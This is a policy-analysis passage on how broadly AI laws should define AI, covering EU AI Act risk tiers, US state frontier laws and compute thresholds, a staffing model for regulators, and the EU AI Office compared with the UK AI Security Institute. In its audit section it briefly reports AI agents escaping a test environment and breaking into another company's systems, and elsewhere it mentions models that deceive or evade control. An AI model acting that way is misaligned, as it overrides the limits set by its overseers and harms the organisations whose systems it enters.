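The appliedAI Institute for Europe concluded from its 2026 count that the Commission's estimate does not hold for German startups, but the count is weaker evidence of a large error than it looks. The Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, while the institute classified each startup by its riskiest product. The 628 startups had 2,451 AI uses between them, and 142 startups had at least one high-risk use. If each of the 142 had exactly one, about 6% of the uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range. The true share is probably higher, since some startups will have several, but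 it can't be calculated from the published totals. The institute also ignored the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, which raises its figure.

None of these samples represents the whole market. The 2023 study covers only general business functions, and nine of its ten personnel systems were high-risk, compared with none of the fourteen in marketing and sales. The 2024 database has many medical devices. All three counts also include only products already described as AI. A broad definition covers a lot of routine forecasting software that never appears on such lists, so the share of covered systems in the heavy tier may well be smaller than any of these figures. But an inspector cares about the number of systems in the heavy tier, which does not shrink because the law also covers harmless ones.

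### Who sorts the systems, and how long it takes

Tiering exempts low-risk tools from most duties, but someone still has to decide which tools are low-risk. The European Commission tells companies not to apply the definition mechanically and to assess each system on its own characteristics. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) says that the criteria for the risk levels are often abstract, that the Act leaves part of the assessment to companies, and that the Commission has never set out a specific method for calculating risk.

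Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built a web tool that sorts systems into the Act's categories through a series of questions, and gave it to 78 employees of a large industrial company. In the first phase, 11 people used it on real projects while the researchers observed. Some struggled to tell whether their system was AI at all, and the term "safety component" caused trouble because other EU laws define it differently. Only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident sorting a system with the tool alone. In the second phase, 67 people worked without supervision, and 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them had trouble with whether any of about twenty other EU laws requires an outside assessor to check the product. The researchers collected their data before the Commission published its guidelines on the definition of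 AI, so deciding whether a system is AI may be easier now.

Some systems are hard to classify because small details change their risk level. According to the appliedAI Institute for Europe, software that plans shifts from predicted customer numbers might be low-risk, but it could easily become high-risk if it also uses employees' personal characteristics. A company that adds such a feature has to classify its product again.

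Defenders of tiering can point out that companies do most of this work, so the regulator need only check the answers that look wrong. Many unclear cases also come from missing information. The 106-system study relied on short public descriptions, and it reported that in discussions with EU institutions, most of the unclear cases looked as if they could be low-risk. The 2024 database supports this to some extent. If 10% of its 641 systems were unclear, then only about 4% of the 535 that the university sorted must have been unclear, against 40% in the original batch. The university used different examples, so the gap does not prove that one team was too cautious, but it does show that the 40% figure is a poor guide to AI systems in general.

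Clear guidance should reduce the time further. In the second phase of the study by Schnitzer and colleagues, participants opened definitions and worked examples more often than any other kind of help, and only six of the 67 looked up an expert's contact details. An answer about one kind of shift-planning software can also serve every company that sells something similar. In May 2026 the Commission issued draft guidelines with practical examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk, according to a notice from Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC, *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026).

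Letting companies classify their own systems only works if someone can check their decisions. In 2021 the Commission rejected a law under which companies would have assessed their own risks against general criteria, because of the uncertainty and cost for business. The exemption for listed systems brought some of that approach back. The Commission later proposed that companies using the exemption should no longer have to register their systems, and EDRi's *AI Omnibus* warned that this risked turning the Act into "a form of self-regulation". Parliament and the Council kept the registration duty, but the letter from Amnesty International complained that both wanted to leave a company's reason for exempting itself out of the database. Officials would then have to ask each company for its reason.

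Better guidance can also expand the high-risk category. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) read the Commission's draft guidance as putting more AI in regulated products in that category than businesses had assumed, and as offering a narrower exemption than many expect. Companies would spend less time working out which tier they are in, and the authorities would have more high-risk systems to inspect.

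## The case for separate frontier laws

Some people would settle the argument over defining AI with two kinds of law. They would leave ordinary software to discrimination law, consumer protection and rules about particular uses, such as hiring or lending. A short, separate statute would cover only the few companies that build frontier models. A regulator that enforced only that statute would not have to triage hiring tools, and the firms that make those tools would have little reason to lobby against the statute.

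California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines an "artificial intelligence model" in much the same words as the EU uses for an AI system. This definition has little effect on who has duties under the act. A tool that ranks job applicants meets it, but the tool's maker has no duties because several narrower definitions limit who does.

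### How the state laws draw the line

SB 53 defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general use, and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

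The count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) or reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). A company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the original run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning has therefore trained a frontier model. A startup that downloads this model and adds a little training is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition counts the computing power that the startup itself has used or intends to use. New York's law similarly leaves out companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

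Every frontier developer in California has a few light duties. It must publish a short report with each new model, with details such as the release date and intended uses, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report to the state, normally every three months, on the risks of using their models inside the company. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving a frontier model that provides expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades human control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

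New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a minimum training cost of $100 million and also covered models distilled from larger ones (smaller models trained to imitate them), according to the Center for Data Innovation. A 2026 amendment replaced this with California's wording. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment also added the $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

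Illinois adopted the same thresholds in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires yearly audits starting in 2028. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings.

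New York and Illinois also divide the cost of running their acts among the large frontier developers. This partly addresses the worry that budgets lag behind scope, because the responsible office can pass on the cost of extra staff. Frontier oversight is still not fully separate, since the attorney general brings the court cases and has many other laws to enforce.

So far, covering few companies has not led to intensive inspection of them. The three acts rely mostly on what developers publish and report, and none requires state approval before a model is released. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That may be right. But supporters of narrow laws also hope that officials will use the time they save to examine frontier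 developers more closely, and these acts give officials only limited means to do so.

| Law | What it covers | Who has the heaviest duties | Who can change the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Foundation models above 10^26 FLOP | Developers with revenue above $500 million | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Same | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from the office that runs the act |
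| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Same | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from the state's emergency management agency |
| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | All general-purpose AI models | Providers of models with systemic risk, with a presumption above 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission |

In the state laws, any foundation model above 10^26 FLOP is a frontier model. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, and crossing it only creates a presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) lists some of the factors the Commission considers, including a model's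 size, benchmark results and number of users. EU officials can therefore correct mistakes in both directions, but they have to spend time reading rebuttals and looking for dangerous models below the threshold, while state officials only have to check two numbers.

### A frontier law can become too broad

A separate law does not eliminate over-inclusion. The projection that the Center for Data Innovation cited comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI first projected each year's largest training run from hardware spending, the price of computing power and the length of the run. It then assumed that other notable models would trail the largest one in roughly the same pattern as between 2010 and 2024, with some adjustments, and counted how many would exceed a given threshold.

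The projected number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 is 235 if recent trends continue, 61 if investment levels off, and 528 if it booms. A law could cover more models than these projections include, because they leave out models that developers keep secret and models too obscure to count as notable, and they count a base model and its later variants only once.

The same projection suggests that, if trends continue, only about 11 notable models released in 2030 would be near the frontier, meaning they used more than a tenth as much training compute as the largest run. By then, a law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover many models that are far from the most capable of their time.

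The regulator's workload, though, depends more on the number of companies than on the number of models, because a developer needs one safety framework and one yearly audit however many models it releases. Epoch AI has also published a list, with entries up to mid-2025, of 33 models that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP. They came from twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of them. At that ratio, 235 models would come from about 85 developers. The real number would probably be lower, since established developers keep releasing new models, and the revenue threshold would spare some of the rest from the heaviest duties. The state laws could therefore become too broad for their purpose and still leave the regulator with a manageable number of developers.

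The EU's rules do less to keep the set of covered models from growing, because their threshold is lower and they have no revenue test. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is five times the states' threshold and fifty times the EU's.

### Ways to keep the threshold up to date

A law could tie its threshold to the leading models instead of a fixed number. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes thresholds that cover only models beyond the current frontier from those that cover models at the frontier. Heim and Koessler thought the EU had chosen the second kind, in which case its figure would have to rise as the frontier moved.

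Suppose a law covered every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest known run. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the law would at first cover more models than the state laws do. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the threshold would reach 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP after one year and 1.25 × 10^27 after two.

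Such a rule would require the regulator to know how large the largest run was, and developers often keep this secret. Epoch AI had to estimate many models' compute from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator could demand the real figures from companies within its reach, but perhaps not from a foreign competitor. Developers would also have trouble predicting whether the law would cover them, because that would depend on their rivals. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it has to consider whether developers can know before training that the act will apply to them.

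A relative threshold also stops covering a model when competitors train bigger ones, even if that model could still help someone make a pathogen.

A law could also let an agency change the compute figure. The European Commission can already do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, but in the three states the legislature has to change the statute. In 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have let a state agency reset the figure from 2027. Bullock and colleagues note that agencies usually have more expertise than legislatures and can update definitions more easily, but that opponents can challenge a regulation in court on grounds that would not work against a statute.

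Agencies aren't always quick, either. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) reports estimates from US federal agencies that a new rule takes between six months and over four years. The Department of Transportation estimated an average of 1.5 years and the Food and Drug Administration 3.5 years. If training compute at the frontier grew fivefold a year, it would increase about 11-fold in 1.5 years and about 280-fold in 3.5 years. Small changes to a definition might take less time, and Congress can authorize faster procedures. One agency relied on an exception for decades to issue weekly limits on agricultural commodities. Legislators who want a threshold that keeps up with AI would be wise to write a fast procedure into the law from the start.

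Updating the number also takes expert time, because someone has to follow the field, propose a new one and defend it against companies that want a different one. The people who can do this are largely the same ones who can judge a developer's safety tests.

A third remedy is to define frontier models by what they can do. The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 covered models above 10^26 FLOP, and also any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The final version dropped this capability test and instead required a covered model to have cost at least $100 million to train. Bullock and colleagues point out that the capability test would have widened coverage to powerful models that needed little compute, whereas the cost test would have narrowed it by excluding models that used a lot of compute cheaply.

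The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a capability-based definition and update it regularly. This definition would match a model's danger more closely than a compute figure, but it would probably require the most work from officials of the three remedies. They would have to choose tests, check the results, replace tests that have become too easy and settle disputes over borderline scores. They also couldn't apply the definition before a model exists, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training starts.

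Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if a law covers a company only once its model shows a dangerous capability, the company has a reason not to look for one. A law can reduce this problem by requiring companies above a compute threshold to test their models, then using the results to decide which companies have the heaviest duties. Companies above the threshold could then not avoid those duties by leaving their models untested, though companies below it still could.

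### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan, in a Carnegie Endowment paper, would avoid most of these problems by applying the law to large developers as firms. Their sample text covers a company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expected five to ten American firms to be building frontier systems. Requirements in financial law also often depend on an institution's size, whereas drug law regulates each product. They think AI services are more like banks than drugs. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, but a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later.

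Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to model-based rules is that training compute has become a worse guide to capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before answering and performs better when given more time to reason. A training threshold ignores the compute a model uses while answering. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding although it was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Training compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but its definition does not mention failed runs or artificial data.

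Some dangers also lie outside any single model. A spy could steal an important algorithm, or an employee could sabotage a developer's safety systems. Many small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model.

Unlike most critics of broad AI definitions, Ball and Ramakrishnan explicitly warn that a fixed threshold "could divert regulators' attention and resources" from the most worrying risks as it covers more models, in a field where governments already have few experts. Companies might also try to stay just under the threshold, so officials would have to audit their training records without making anyone safer. The paper gives no evidence from a regulator that this has happened, and the frontier laws that could provide it are very new.

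They are just as critical of use-based rules for frontier AI. Users can do little to detect that a model deceives people, since the problem arises in training, and legislators can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Such rules can also be very broad. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small business advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm. But they also say the bill did not apply to users that count as small businesses, so the example works better for a larger company.

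The obvious way for a company to avoid a spending test is to split into several smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat firms under common control as one in banking and labour law, and that such a split would be easy to spot in an industry with so few leading companies. The state laws similarly count the revenue of affiliates.

A harder objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer beyond making infrastructure more resilient and perhaps regulating a second group of firms. California's legislature also acknowledged, in the findings of SB 53, that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

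Spending is also an imperfect guide to danger. A company that spends $1.1 billion on a mediocre model would be covered, while one that makes a breakthrough with $900 million would not. A spending threshold would become outdated too, though more slowly than a compute threshold. In Epoch AI's data, spending on hardware for the largest training run has grown about threefold a year, while compute has grown 4.6-fold.

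Spending may still be a better test than revenue. A young company that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing could train one of the world's most capable models and have only light duties under the state laws. The Carnegie proposal would cover it fully.

The state laws already combine the two approaches. They identify a developer by its model, but a large developer's framework must also cover internal governance, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses its models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this kind of mixture as a sensible intermediate step.

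### Leaving harmful uses to other laws

A frontier law does not cover the simpler systems that worry defenders of a broad definition. Software that wrongly accuses thousands of benefit claimants of fraud does not pose a catastrophic risk as the state laws define it. If legislators pass a frontier law and then lose interest in AI, those claimants will have only the protection they had before.

Supporters of separate laws reply that other statutes can cover these harms, and that states have already begun to adopt them. The Center for Data Innovation points to Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, changes to Illinois's Human Rights Act and California's rules on automated decision-making, which all apply according to how people use a system. Each law can then define AI to suit its own purpose, so a lending law could cover simple credit-scoring formulas without affecting frontier developers.

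New York and Illinois also provide that the duties in their frontier acts add to those in other laws, so complying with the frontier act doesn't excuse a developer from discrimination law. This preserves existing protections but creates no new ones. In a state with a frontier law but no law on automated decisions, many people would still be protected only by general rules, which may be hard to apply to software.

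The dispute over definitions also continues under separate laws. A law about hiring tools must define which tools it covers, and its enforcers must decide which cases to handle first. If the same attorney general's office enforces both laws, that work can still take staff from frontier oversight.

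## A worked example of a regulator with limited staff

Critics of broad definitions, defenders of them and supporters of separate frontier laws disagree largely about quantities, such as how many hours a regulator spends on a harmless system. A small model can show how much each quantity matters. Its staff count comes from *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), which reports that the AI Office unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people in July 2026. The other inputs are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

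Full reviews per year = (H − sL) / h

The regulator's staff work H hours a year in total. The law covers L low-risk systems, and each one requires an average of s staff hours, for instance because someone complains about it. A full review of one dangerous system takes h hours. The result can't exceed the number of dangerous systems the law covers.

Suppose each of the 36 people works 1,600 hours a year, so H is 57,600. A full review takes 2,000 hours, and there are 30 dangerous systems. A narrow law covers only those 30, while a broad law also covers 10,000 low-risk systems.

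| Law | Hours spent on low-risk systems | Full reviews per year |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 28.8 |
| Broad, two hours per low-risk system | 20,000 | 18.8 |
| Broad, automated registration (six minutes per system) | 1,000 | 28.3 |
| Broad, two hours per system, 12.5 extra staff | 20,000 | 28.8 |

Under the broad law, the regulator completes ten fewer reviews a year, a drop of about a third. Every 12 minutes added to the average low-risk case means one fewer review. The loss almost disappears if software handles the registrations, and disappears completely if the legislature pays for 12.5 more staff.

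The model gives all the work to one office, so it fits a small country or a US state better than the EU. Counts of the AI Office unit's staff also vary. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites about 40 people, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives over 40. With 40 people, the model's office can do 30 reviews under the narrow law, which is the limit, and 22 under the broad law.

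### How long a full review takes

A 2,000-hour review is about 15 months of work for one person. The only outside investigation of a serious incident in 2026 took much less. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, which is 144 hours of work at eight hours a day each. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) estimates that auditors would need about 1,000 hours to pilot one kind of audit, which checks how well a frontier lab's staff understand its work.

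Other estimates are far higher. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) estimated the staff that each part of an audit might need within one to three years if the risks were high. Four parts would each take 10 to 100 person-months: having experts probe a model for dangerous capabilities, drawing out behaviour such as deception, studying how people use the model, and assessing its effects on society. The low estimates total about 5,300 hours, and the high estimates would take nearly all of the 36 people's working year. Stein and colleagues call their figures rough.

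The dilution argument depends only partly on how long a review takes. If each review takes 5,300 hours, the regulator can complete about 11 under the narrow law and about 7 under the broad one. That is still a loss of about a third, because the low-risk systems take the same share of staff time. If a review takes less than about 1,250 hours, the broad law causes no loss, because the regulator can review all 30 dangerous systems under either law.

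Defenders of broad definitions would add that inspectors get faster with practice. In this example, practice on ordinary cases would have to cut a full review from 2,000 hours to about 1,300 to make up for the time those cases take.

Every review in the model is also equally valuable. A sensible regulator would start with the most worrying systems, so the ten reviews it gives up would be the least important. If five of the 30 systems pose most of the danger and officials can tell which five, they can review all five under either law.

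### Systems that escape the narrow law

So far the example has assumed that the narrow law covers every dangerous system. Suppose instead that some fall outside its definition, because they were relabelled or the drafters missed them, while the broad law still covers all 30.

The first escape doesn't change the number of reviews, because the staff can't review all 30 systems. Each later escape means one fewer review. The two laws allow the same number of reviews when 18.8 dangerous systems remain in the narrow law's scope, or when about 37% have escaped. The narrow law still allows slightly more reviews than the broad one with 11 escapes, but fewer with 12.

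That figure depends heavily on the number of dangerous systems. The example's 30 is close to Epoch AI's median projection for notable models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027, but Epoch AI's other scenarios give about 10 and 80. If there are only 10, the regulator can review all of them under the broad law, so the narrow law does worse if even one escapes it. If there are 80, about 77% would have to escape before the narrow law did worse.

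The number of dangerous systems will probably grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. With 81 dangerous systems, the same 36 people could review about 36% of them under the narrow law and 23% under the broad law. Escape then has little effect on the number of reviews, since officials have plenty of other systems to review. It may still have a large effect on safety, because a developer with something to hide has the most reason to escape.

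### The chance that the law survives

Anthropic's version of the dilution argument was about politics. We can include it by multiplying the number of reviews by the chance that the law stays in force. If the narrow law has a 0.8 chance and the broad law 0.5, the expected number of reviews is 23.0 for the narrow law (0.8 × 28.8) and 9.4 for the broad one (0.5 × 18.8). The narrow law now has almost two and a half times as many expected reviews as the broad one, up from about one and a half times as many before this adjustment.

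In this example, the lower odds of survival do about as much damage as the 20,000 hours of low-risk work, and extra staff cannot fix it. Even if the regulator under the broad law could review all 30 dangerous systems, the expected number would be only 15. The share of systems that must escape before the broad law does better also rises from 37% to 61%.

The result is just as sensitive in the other direction. If consumer groups and unions defend a broad law well enough to swap the two chances, the broad law scores higher, 15.0 to 14.4.

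This calculation assumes that a failed law disappears completely. Legislators might instead remove only the duties on low-risk systems, which would turn the broad law into the narrow one and give the regulator its 20,000 hours back. If that happens whenever the broad law fails, the expected number is 23.8 (half of 18.8 plus half of 28.8), slightly more than for the narrow law. The EU's 2026 amendment was a mild version of this, since it postponed the high-risk rules but let the AI Office's powers over frontier models start on time.

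### Counting the harm that simple systems do

The 20,000 hours spent on low-risk systems may still do some good. Suppose, again leaving survival aside, that the regulator uses them to find and stop 25 harmful tools, such as a lending formula that discriminates. The choice is then between ten more frontier reviews and stopping those 25 tools. The broad law is better unless one frontier review is worth more than stopping 2.5 of those tools.

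Whether a review is worth 2.5 harmful tools depends on how likely it is to prevent a catastrophe. If each harmful tool costs its victims $1 million, a review must prevent $2.5 million of harm on average to break even. A 1 in 400 chance of preventing $1 billion of damage, California's threshold for a catastrophic risk, would be just enough. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 50 should therefore want the narrow law, while someone who thinks it is 1 in 10,000 should want the broad one, and neither could prove the other wrong from a regulator's records.

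Each law's chance of surviving politically also changes this comparison. With chances of 0.8 and 0.5, the broad law is better only if a frontier review is worth less than about 0.9 harmful tools.

### Two laws instead of one

Supporters of separate frontier laws can reply that the legislature could pass both a frontier law, staffed by the 36 people, and a law on harmful uses with 12.5 people of its own. If the frontier law has a 0.8 chance of survival and the other law 0.5, the expected results are as follows.

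| Arrangement | Staff | Expected frontier reviews | Expected harmful tools stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow law only | 36 | 23.0 | 0 |
| One broad law | 36 | 9.4 | 12.5 |
| One broad law with extra staff | 48.5 | 14.4 | 12.5 |
| Two separate laws | 48.5 | 23.0 | 12.5 |

Two laws do best in this example, but only because the frontier law no longer shares the broad law's lower odds of surviving. If both arrangements were equally likely to survive, a broad law with the same 48.5 people would do just as well, as long as nobody moved the frontier team to other work. If the same 36 people have to enforce both laws, the number of frontier reviews falls back to 18.8, even before adjusting for the odds of survival.

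### The quantities in dispute

People can agree on the formula and still prefer different laws because they expect different values for forced hours, budget growth, escape and survival.

Forced hours can be low even under a very wide law. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that manufacturers listed more than 50,000 medical devices with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2003 and 2007, and that about 67% were exempt from review before sale. If 67% of the model's low-risk systems needed no attention, officials could spend six hours on each of the others and still average two. But the FDA also put 342 submissions for devices in its highest-risk class through the lighter of its two reviews, because it had not finished writing the rules requiring the stricter one. An agency can therefore save hours by treating dangerous products as ordinary ones,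 and the formula would count that as a success. A regulator also can't control some of its workload. Data protection complaints to the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) rose significantly in 2025/26, according to Local Government Lawyer.

The regulator can hire the 12.5 extra people only if its budget grows. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that the AI Office planned to hire 53 more staff as it centralized enforcement, so an increase of that size is plausible. A broad law can also raise money through fees. In the UK, organisations that handle personal data must pay for the ICO's data protection work, and larger organisations pay more. ICO's *Financial Report* (2026) lists £98.0 million from these fees in 2025/26, against £79.6 million in staff costs. The ICO has just over 1.2 million organisations on its register, so the average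 fee is roughly £80. The same fee on 10,000 low-risk systems would bring in £800,000, or £64,000 for each of the 12.5 people. That may be too little to hire someone who can test a frontier model, though perhaps enough for someone who checks registrations. The ICO also estimates that up to 2 million organisations that should have registered have not, so a regulator cannot count on collecting every fee it is owed.

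Escape is hard to measure because officials rarely know what they have missed. Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and has identified another 22 that it believes fall below that threshold but could not confidently rule out. If all 22 were above it, a regulator relying on public information would miss 40% of the 55 models. It would still have 33 to review, more than the 36 people in the example could manage in a year. A regulator that can demand training records should miss fewer, unless the developers are abroad and ignore it.

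Survival is the hardest quantity to estimate, because we can observe whether a legislature keeps a law but not how likely it was to do so. The comparison also depends on the period the probabilities cover. If 0.8 and 0.5 are the chances of lasting a decade, the narrow law is 1.6 times as likely to still exist at the end of it. If they are the chances of lasting each year, the narrow law is about ten times as likely to still exist after five years.

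## Whether broad laws drain or build enforcement capacity

The 36 people in the worked example are real staff at the EU's AI Office, whose short history is the best available test of the staffing argument. The European Commission set up the office in 2024 to help carry out the AI Act, which covers far more than frontier models. If a broad law drains capacity from frontier oversight, the effect should show in how the office divides its staff and in what happened in 2026, when legislators gave it many more systems to oversee.

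### How many people work on frontier models

In May 2024 the Commission announced that the office would open the next month with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The office was still short of that in autumn 2025, when *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, put the total at more than 125. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares (2026) that the office had 145 staff, as reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

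About half of those 145 people work in the two teams that do most of the enforcement. The regulation and compliance team has 34 people, and the AI safety team, which monitors the most capable models, has 38. The office also funds research on AI and robotics and helps bring European models into commercial use, according to TechRepublic's *What is the EU's AI Office?*

Published staff counts for the safety unit differ slightly. Before the office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave 71 for the safety and compliance units together, which leaves 37 for safety if compliance had 34. The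 *New York Times* found about 40 in September, in an article summarized by Uuk.

| When | Source | People in the AI safety unit |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2026 | Virkkunen, in Agence Europe | Over 40 |
| 28 July 2026 | Stan | 36 |
| 30 July 2026 | Soares | 38 |
| Late July 2026 | Politis | About 37, by subtraction |
| September 2026 | *New York Times*, in Uuk | About 40 |

The late July figures differ by at most two, which one resignation and one new arrival could explain. Virkkunen's earlier figure is higher, so either the unit shrank slightly or Virkkunen counted differently, perhaps by including vacancies or staff on loan. About 40 is a reasonable working estimate.

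On 31 July, McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported for the Associated Press that the EU was expanding the office with "an additional 38 people". These are new posts, separate from the 38 people already in the safety unit. Soares reported that the new posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, and Politis reported that about 40 positions should open during 2027, so they do not belong in a 2026 count.

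### Why the frontier unit is small

Most people who have weighed the EU AI Office's size against its duties think it is too small. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people. They now have about 72. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

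Some evidence suggests that the Act's breadth is partly to blame. When the Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, it wrote that the office's staff were already "fully allocated" to implementing it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that a year later the office was consulting on a template to help organisations assess how their high-risk AI systems affect fundamental rights. That work exists only because the Act covers much more than frontier models. But it looks like work for lawyers in the compliance unit, and nothing published shows the safety unit's engineers doing it.

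Many more of the office's staff work on promoting AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces* questioned whether innovation, safety and regulation belong in one organisation when their aims often conflict. That concern is fair, but a narrower definition of AI would not resolve it. The Commission could have assigned research funding to another body under any definition, and could have given the same mixed mandate to an office that regulated only ten developers.

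The timing also counts against diversion as the main cause. In the autumn of 2025 the office was already struggling to hire, although the high-risk duties had not begun and it had no recruitment software to inspect under them. Its safety unit had no head, and the post of lead scientific adviser was still empty about nine months after applications closed in December 2024. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

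Nearly all the explanations Transformer collected were about recruitment. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn over a million dollars a year. Rigid pay scales leave the Commission little room to offer more. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said the pool of European AI talent is very small and the best people often move to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris.

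A law that covered only frontier developers would not change this unless legislators also exempted the staff enforcing it from the pay scales and the citizenship rule. They might be more willing to do that for a small specialist body than for a department that handles everything from chatbots to research grants. The United Kingdom did something similar.

### The British comparison

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. It operates without an AI statute, broad or narrow. It launched in 2023 and had around 250 employees by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Transformer reports that AISI began with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, so its starting budget was about two and a half times as large. This ratio is rough because the two bodies may have spent the money over different periods.

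Besides having more money, the institute can pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the government deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. In 2025 at least two people left the AI Office to join it.

Uuk suggested to Transformer that the institute's staff may be able to concentrate entirely on advanced models, which is an argument for a separate frontier law. This focus probably also helps with recruitment, since a researcher who wants to test dangerous capabilities may not want to join a body that also handles chatbot labels. But Britain changed the budget, pay, hiring rules and mandate all at once. Any of the first three changes would have helped an office with a broad mandate too, so the comparison cannot show how much the narrow focus contributed.

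The institute also lacks the AI Office's regulatory powers. It cannot fine developers or order them to hand over documents, so it relies on their cooperation. Britain's experience therefore shows that a government can assemble a large technical team without a broad law, but not that the team could enforce one.

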